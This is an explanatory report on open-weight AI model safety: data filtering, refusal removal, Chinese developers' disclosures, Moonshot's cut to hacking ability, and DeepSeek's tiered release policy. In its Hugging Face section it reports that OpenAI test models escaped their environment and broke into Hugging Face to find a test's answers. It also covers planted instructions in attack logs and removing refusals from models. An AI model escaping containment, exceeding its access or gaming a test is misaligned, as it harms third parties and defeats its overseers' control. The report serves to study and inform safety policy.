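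Owners can limit the damage whichever model they choose. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. An agent that can read email but can't send any is much less useful to an attacker, even if it follows every planted instruction.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

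Removing a model's refusals gives users access to what it learned in training, but can't directly add knowledge it never had. Developers can therefore try to filter hazardous material out of the training data before the main training run, when a model acquires most of its knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their filter searched each document for a list of terms related to biological threats. One version removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

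The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. On the harder version of the test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. Retraining on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back.

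The protection is limited, because the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues supplied one. An attacker with a good library and a search tool could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text helped, but no model resisted retraining and supplied passages together. The researchers measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon.

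*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a more recent study, suggests that the effect of filtering alone can wear off quickly. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to about one billion parameters and measured how much medical text each needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried a method that repeatedly pushes the model away from medical text during the main training run. The table gives the results for their largest models.

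| Protection | Medical text needed to catch up | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 time |
| Filtering documents, then removing knowledge after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

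The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Suppression slightly worsened the model's general performance and did more damage in biology, which overlaps with medicine. These losses would be a drawback in a model meant for scientists.

Even the strongest protection was cheap to undo in absolute terms. The largest model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 20.6 billion in all, so the attacker needed only about

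$$\frac{2.09\ \text{million}}{20{,}600\ \text{million}}\approx 0.01\%$$

as much text as the developer had used.

The two studies got very different results for filtering, perhaps because they tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialised questions, and their filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted text, and theirs caught up after 0.1 million tokens, though prediction may improve partly because a model picks up the style of medical papers. The studies also differed in model size and subject. Filtering probably makes specialised knowledge harder to restore than general familiarity with a field, but nobody has shown how well it resists further training in a model as large as Kimi K3.

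One example is Evo 2, a biology model that works with genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. Retraining it on those genomes restored some of the abilities that could be misused. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the protection remained.

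Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can protect against misuse of whole scientific fields, but that it doesn't reliably remove knowledge of narrow topics or general habits such as complying with harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering helps prevent hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that had never seen an exploit would be safer to publish but worse at finding and fixing security flaws.

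If one developer filtered its training data effectively and another did not, that difference would hold up better after download than a difference in refusals. For now, the two countries are hard to compare on filtering. OpenAI's filtering had little measurable effect on gpt-oss's knowledge of biology, and Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

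The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) could make the choice easier for developers. It concentrates hazardous knowledge in one part of a model, so a single training run produces both a full version and a version without that part. A developer could publish the reduced version and offer the full one only to approved users. So far the researchers have tested the method only on small models and harmless subjects, and they expect that people could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

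### What happened at Hugging Face

Guardrails also cause problems, mostly for the people who leave them in place. An attacker can remove refusals from a local model, while a security team that uses a hosted service has to accept the host's decision. In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team ran into this problem during a real attack.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the company's systems and took several sets of login details. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

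Popular accounts gave the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, a larger role than Hugging Face did. The headline of Wei's (2026) opinion article, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, credits it with stopping the attack, although the article itself describes analysis and support. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) writes that the company used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis. A separate AI-based monitoring system had already raised the alarm, and the company doesn't say which model that system used.

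The American company OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and switched off the filters it uses in its products. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

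The incident is good evidence that guardrails can hinder defenders. It is much weaker evidence of a difference between Chinese and American models, because Hugging Face compared hosted services with a model on its own machines. The disclosure doesn't mention trying an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss or Nemotron, which would also have run without a host's filter. It also doesn't mention altering GLM-5.2. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but not technical work without a stated criminal purpose, so it is not surprising that the model did not refuse to read attack logs.

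In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik argues that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Forlini reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told his followers there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty.

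Olejnik's point is sound for defenders. Sacks's point doesn't follow, because the same ability to handle attack code helps criminals, and most companies under attack could use either a Chinese or an American open model for the analysis. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also called for all defenders to have unrestricted models, but he runs a business built on open models. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

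Developers and security teams can make guardrails less of an obstacle to defensive work without removing them. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets approved security teams use its models with fewer restrictions. This will help a team only if it joins before an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable local model ready, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data inside the company.

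A team that follows this advice should care about hijacking, because attack logs contain text the attacker wrote, and an attacker who expects an AI model to read them can plant instructions there. A model used to read these logs is more useful if it answers awkward security questions but refuses planted instructions than if it refuses both.

### Testing a model by trying to break it

Adam Hadley, who directs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to try to remove their own models' guardrails before publishing the weights, and to report the results. If the guardrails can be removed and the model is highly capable, Hadley suggests a controlled release or none at all. In a pilot test the organisation ran, two altered open models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism or violent extremism.

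Hadley generally supports open models and values them for privacy, cost and national independence. But developers can't correct weights once they are published, so testing has to happen before release. Outsiders can't tell how well the largest new models, such as Kimi K3, would withstand tampering unless someone tests them.

Hadley knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind. OpenAI's published tests of a retrained gpt-oss come close, however.

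All 21 models in *TamperBench* failed, so requiring guardrails to survive tampering would block nearly every open release, including models too weak to be dangerous. Murphy and colleagues propose a more practical standard, which is to assess every fine-tunable model as if its refusals were already gone. A developer would have to show that the altered model is safe enough to publish, and a low jailbreak rate on the original would not count as evidence.

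## What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot disclose and how they now decide releases

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which models it will release as open weights. It will test each candidate without the filters that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. Murphy and colleagues had proposed assessing such models as if their refusals had been removed too.

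The policy is unusually detailed for a Chinese developer. Most of what outsiders know about the guardrails of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot comes from third-party tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31.

### What the three companies publish

DeepSeek has disclosed more than its reputation suggests, but unevenly. In its general account of how it trains models, it promises "comprehensive technical reports for each model" but gives no results for the safety tests it mentions. It describes filters that remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringements from the training data, but does not list hacking or biological weapons, the main American concerns.

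DeepSeek's account may have been written mainly for regulators and ordinary users. It covers personal data and false answers at greater length than misuse, and Chow notes in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the account appeared while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry.

The paper on R1 is far more informative. The table compares it with OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss.

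| Item | OpenAI on gpt-oss | DeepSeek on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| How it trained refusals | Method | Method, number of steps and number of labelled prompts |
| Jailbreak results for the weights alone | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak results with a filter | No | Yes |
| Other companies' models in the same tests | No | Yes |
| When the results appeared | With the weights | Months after the weights |

DeepSeek gave more detail than OpenAI on several of these items, including embarrassing results for R1 without its filter. But DeepSeek published the evaluation only with the later *Nature* version of the paper, so a company choosing a model in February 2025 could not use it.

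OpenAI also reported how dangerous gpt-oss became once its refusals were removed, and it named outside reviewers who had criticised its method. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter, but did not remove the model's refusals in any of those tests. It did pay Concordia AI to assess a later model, V4 Pro 0813.

Alibaba has documented Qwen3Guard, a guard model that companies hosting Qwen can add as a filter, better than the refusals trained into Qwen itself. It published a full technical report that explains how it trained Qwen3Guard, but Cisco's researchers found that its technical report on the Qwen model they tested did not acknowledge safety or security.

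Moonshot made its most specific disclosure when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the announcement as a launch post that mostly lists benchmark gains, not a technical report. One section, however, explains how Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which Maier calls unusual for a model launch.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that few developers of open models share their training data and code along with the weights. Without that data, outsiders can still test whether a model refuses a request, but they can't look up which training examples led it to refuse.

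### Audits of disclosure

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the SemiAnalysis review. The review covers models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The figures in the two middle rows of the table were calculated by subtraction.

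| What the developer published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

For 22 of the 31 models with results (71%), those results came after launch, too late to stop an open release.

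The 3.6% probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than a count of their main models would. DeepSeek released R1 with six distilled models. If each counts as a release, a thorough evaluation of R1 covers only one release in seven, or 14%, even though R1 mattered most. A developer that publishes many small variants will score badly on this measure even if it tests every main model.

The review also covers only Chinese companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft have released many open models and variants too, and without the same count for them, the 3.6% can't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones.

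The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* rates both Chinese and American companies. It placed the top three companies substantially above a second group made up of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The second group had major gaps in its disclosure of risk assessments, its safety frameworks and its governance arrangements, such as whistleblowing policies.

Two of the five companies in that group, xAI and Meta, are American, and Meta was for years the best-known American developer of open models. As in the jailbreak tests, the result depends on which American company is used for comparison. But the index rates companies, and a company with a good whistleblowing policy can still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

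Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores companies item by item, and a company can score zero on an item because its disclosure was too incomplete to count. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek zero for explaining how it acquires training data, even though the report quotes the company's statements about web pages, e-books and licensed data. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives Alibaba zero for telling users that their data may be used in training, because Alibaba says so for its Qwen chatbot but doesn't say which other products contribute data. Both items concern data rather than refusals, so a low total on CRFM's index would be weak evidence of poor guardrails.

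### Tests that nobody outside has seen

China Economic Review adds that the companies may have run tests privately. There is good evidence that they did.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all run public services in China, so each has very probably used the refusal test in the national standard, though the standard doesn't require that test to cover hacking or biological weapons.

DeepSeek also seems to have assessed more serious risks well before its policy. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for risks to public safety and social stability. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not establish when the evaluation took place or what it covered. Chang and Hsiao say companies keep such information confidential because Beijing is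 cautious. If they are right, a Chinese company has the usual commercial reasons to withhold alarming results and a further reason that an American company lacks.

Z.ai almost certainly did safety work on GLM-5.2 that it did not report. It had reported no results on safeguards or agent security, yet the model did fairly well when CAISI tested it on malicious cyber requests and public hijacking attacks. A model is unlikely to do fairly well on such tests unless its developer trained it to.

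How much silence reveals depends on how often a developer publishes when it has something to publish. Let $t$ be the probability that a developer tested a model, and $s$ the probability that it publishes the results if it did. Then

$$P(\text{tested}\mid\text{nothing published})=\frac{t(1-s)}{1-ts}$$

A missing safety section would be a warning sign in a model card from OpenAI, which normally includes one, but it is weak evidence about a company that rarely publishes safety results. Suppose an outsider starts out 80% confident that a developer tested its model. Finding no published results should lower that confidence to 79% if the developer publishes only 5% of its results, and to 29% if it publishes 90% of them.

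This is a reason not to assume that Alibaba skipped testing because it published no results, but it doesn't excuse the lack of disclosure. A hospital or bank that wants to use Qwen can't rely on results it can't see, so it has to repeat work that Alibaba may already have done.

In January 2025, Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that Chinese and American companies were already making increasingly similar promises. The SemiAnalysis count, which runs to September 2026, suggests that publication of results did not keep pace with those promises.

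### How Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, Beijing time, and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability. It did this before publishing the weights, as fears of AI-powered cyberattacks grew, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

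So Moonshot made the new model a worse hacker than it could have been, but a far better one than the model it replaced. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. With it, the score rose by 48. Moonshot gave up

$$\frac{90.5-81}{90.5-33}\approx 17\%$$

of the improvement. K3 was already willing to attempt exploits, and people can now download a model that scores more than twice as high.

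The drop may also be less certain than it looks. The three percentages match 19, 17 and 7 tasks out of 21, and no smaller number of tasks gives 90.5%. If the test had 21 tasks, the model completed two fewer after the removal, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.7). The same percentages could also come from a larger test or an average over several runs, which would be stronger evidence.

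Repeated attempts could cancel much of the effect. If the model's failures are random, an attacker who tries each task twice succeeds

$$1-(1-0.81)^2\approx 96\%$$

of the time, more often than the unrestricted version would on one try. If the model instead always fails at the same tasks, trying again doesn't help. That second case is the one Moonshot should hope for, because it would mean the model lacks certain skills altogether.

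Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can now check the 81%. Checking the drop would also require the version that scored 90.5%, which nobody outside the company has.

#### Whether the limit survives a download

Everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the version that scores 81%, and neither a jailbreak nor refusal removal can bring out a skill the model never learned. Moonshot's decision is therefore one of the few safety choices by a Chinese developer that affects people who run the weights privately.

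Maier writes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, in which Moonshot gave it much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot therefore most likely left hacking out of that later training. Whatever K3 had learned about software flaws from its main training run is still in K3.1 Pro. Leaving hacking out at this stage is probably less durable than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which came before the main training run.

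Someone with a good collection of hacking exercises might be able to give the model the training it missed. Training a model of nearly three trillion parameters is too expensive for most criminals but not for a government. Moonshot could estimate the cost by retraining its own model on the removed material and reporting how quickly the score returned to 90.5%.

The decision still matters for the comparison between countries because it shows that a leading Chinese developer measured a dangerous ability before release, accepted a lower score and announced it. The small gap between K3.1 Pro's two scores also gives other developers rough evidence that removing data late in training has achieved little so far.

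### Alibaba keeps its best models closed

Since late 2025, Alibaba has not published the weights of its top Qwen models, but it still releases those of smaller ones, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026.

Keeping a model closed limits misuse more reliably than refusals do, because nobody can remove the guardrails from a model they can't download. But a company that wants customers to pay for its best model has reason to keep it closed even if it isn't dangerous. Alibaba's decision alone doesn't show that safety was the motive, and it gives outsiders no test for when a smaller Qwen model has become too capable to publish.

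### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek has now described such a test in a policy summary, which runs to 12 pages according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework for assessing and managing its own models' risks, as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports, so it describes how the company intends to behave and is not a contract.

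A new model goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Risk areas.** DeepSeek assesses the model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself.
2. **Release channel.** It considers its website and API separately from a release of the weights. Approval for one doesn't carry over to the other.
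3. **Tests.** It measures what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the protections work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Every candidate for open release also goes through tests in all four areas without server-side filters.
4. **Tier.** It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, and assigns it to tier L1, L2 or L3 in each area.
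5. **Decision.** The tier determines what DeepSeek must do before it can publish the weights.

DeepSeek places importance on the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains this with the example of deception. A model that can deceive people but is not inclined to poses a different risk from one that is both able and inclined to. The distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for a downloaded one, because users can retrain its inclinations, as refusal removal shows.

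For each risk area, let $m$ be the new model's ability, $o$ that of the strongest open-weight model and $f$ that of the leading closed models. The tiers are then

$$\text{tier}=\begin{cases}\text{L1} & m<o\\ \text{L2} & o\le m<f\\ \text{L3} & m\ge f\end{cases}$$

assuming, as is usual, that the best closed model is ahead of the best open one. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek does this separately for each area and doesn't use an overall ranking. A model that is mediocre in general can still be the best in the world at writing exploits.

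| Tier | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Committee approval and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that level and the risk that remains after its precautions. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

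The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it considers this necessary. The people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release.

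### One invented model

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model, X, and can score each of its abilities from 0 to 100. The numbers below are invented.

| Risk area | Model X | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 45 | 40 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 30 | 50 | 65 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 62 | 55 | 60 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 25 | 40 | L1 |

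X is behind the best closed models in three of the four areas, and its average of 39 is below the strongest open model's 43, so a rule based on overall ranking would have allowed its release. But DeepSeek has to meet the L3 conditions before publishing the weights because of X's manipulation score. It can still offer X on its website if X passes the separate assessment for hosted services, where DeepSeek can use filters and ban accounts.

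If the red-line analysis finds too little margin, DeepSeek keeps the weights private. According to 凤凰网, it can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Suppose it retrains X and the manipulation score falls to 50. X would drop to L1 for manipulation but remain L2 for cyberattacks, so the committee would still have to approve it.

Then Moonshot publishes a model that scores 48 for cyberattacks. X hasn't changed, but the strongest open model is now ahead of it in every area, so X becomes L1 throughout and DeepSeek can publish it without the committee's approval.

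### What DeepSeek left to judgement

That last step follows much the same reasoning as OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, and it makes DeepSeek's caution depend on that of its least cautious competitor.

The policy's red lines set an absolute limit, which is an advantage over a purely relative standard. But only L2 and L3 models need a red-line analysis, so the limit is weakest where DeepSeek expects the least risk. Suppose the red line for cyberattacks were at 42 and X were at 45. While X is L2, the analysis should catch that it is over the line. Once Moonshot's release has made X an L1 model, only the standard assessment could block its release. DeepSeek could close this gap by checking every open candidate against the red lines, whatever its tier.

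The strict tiers may also rarely apply. A model's tier depends on what it can do, so weak refusals don't raise it. Based on Concordia AI's capability results, V4 Pro 0813 would have been L1 in all four of DeepSeek's areas and would not have needed the committee's approval, despite its weakness against adaptive jailbreaks.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews, so there may be no scores as neat as X's. Its staff have to choose the reference models, the tests and how large a margin is enough, and each choice can change the outcome. For example, a candidate may beat the strongest open model on a hacking benchmark when it is allowed 300 messages but lose when it is allowed 50. Developers can train a model to score just below a fixed limit, but outsiders can see when a model has crossed one.

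Testing "without filters" could mean removing only the filters on DeepSeek's servers, which would show what a casual user could get from an unmodified copy. To learn what a skilled attacker could get, DeepSeek would have to remove the model's refusals as well, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. DeepSeek's separate measurement of what a model can do might also show this, but only if the testers stop the model from refusing their questions, because a model that refuses to discuss biology would otherwise appear to know no biology.

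DeepSeek must consider a phased release for L2 models, perhaps with a delay like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, but doesn't have to carry one out. Such a delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws that a model can find, but it doesn't make the published weights safer.

The committee may prevent careless releases, or it may be a formality. Its members come from inside the company, including the product team, which has an interest in releasing models. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly enforce their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek also has commercial reasons to withhold its best weights, since customers would then have to pay for access. A blocked release would therefore not prove that the decision was made for safety reasons.

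According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek weighs possible misuse against the benefits to defenders, who can run open models on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Considering both is reasonable in principle, but it adds another judgement that can change a decision either way, because nobody has a good way to compare the attacks a model helps prevent with those it makes possible.

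### What outsiders will learn about a release

DeepSeek has promised to state in the model card of each future release which risks it assessed and why it published the model. This would be a clear improvement on releases with no safety information, because a buyer would at least know that someone had examined the model for biological risks.

ChinaTechNews reports that the promise doesn't cover the full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. DeepSeek must record the margin for an L3 model in writing, but the record is internal. DeepSeek could therefore truthfully state in a model card that the committee had found a sufficient margin, without revealing the test methods, the results or where the red line was.

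Under SemiAnalysis's method, a statement like that would probably move a model out of the group of 813 with no safety disclosure, but not into the group of 31 with published results. To get a model into the group of 31, DeepSeek would have to publish numbers, such as how often the model refused harmful requests without a filter, as it did for R1.

DeepSeek could reasonably keep some details private, such as a list of the biology questions a model answers well, which would help people trying to do harm. CAISI keeps its own biology questions secret for similar reasons. DeepSeek could still publish each model's tier in the four areas, the reference models it used, and the results of the tests run without filters. An outside laboratory could then download the weights, run comparable tests and check whether it would assign the model to the same tier.
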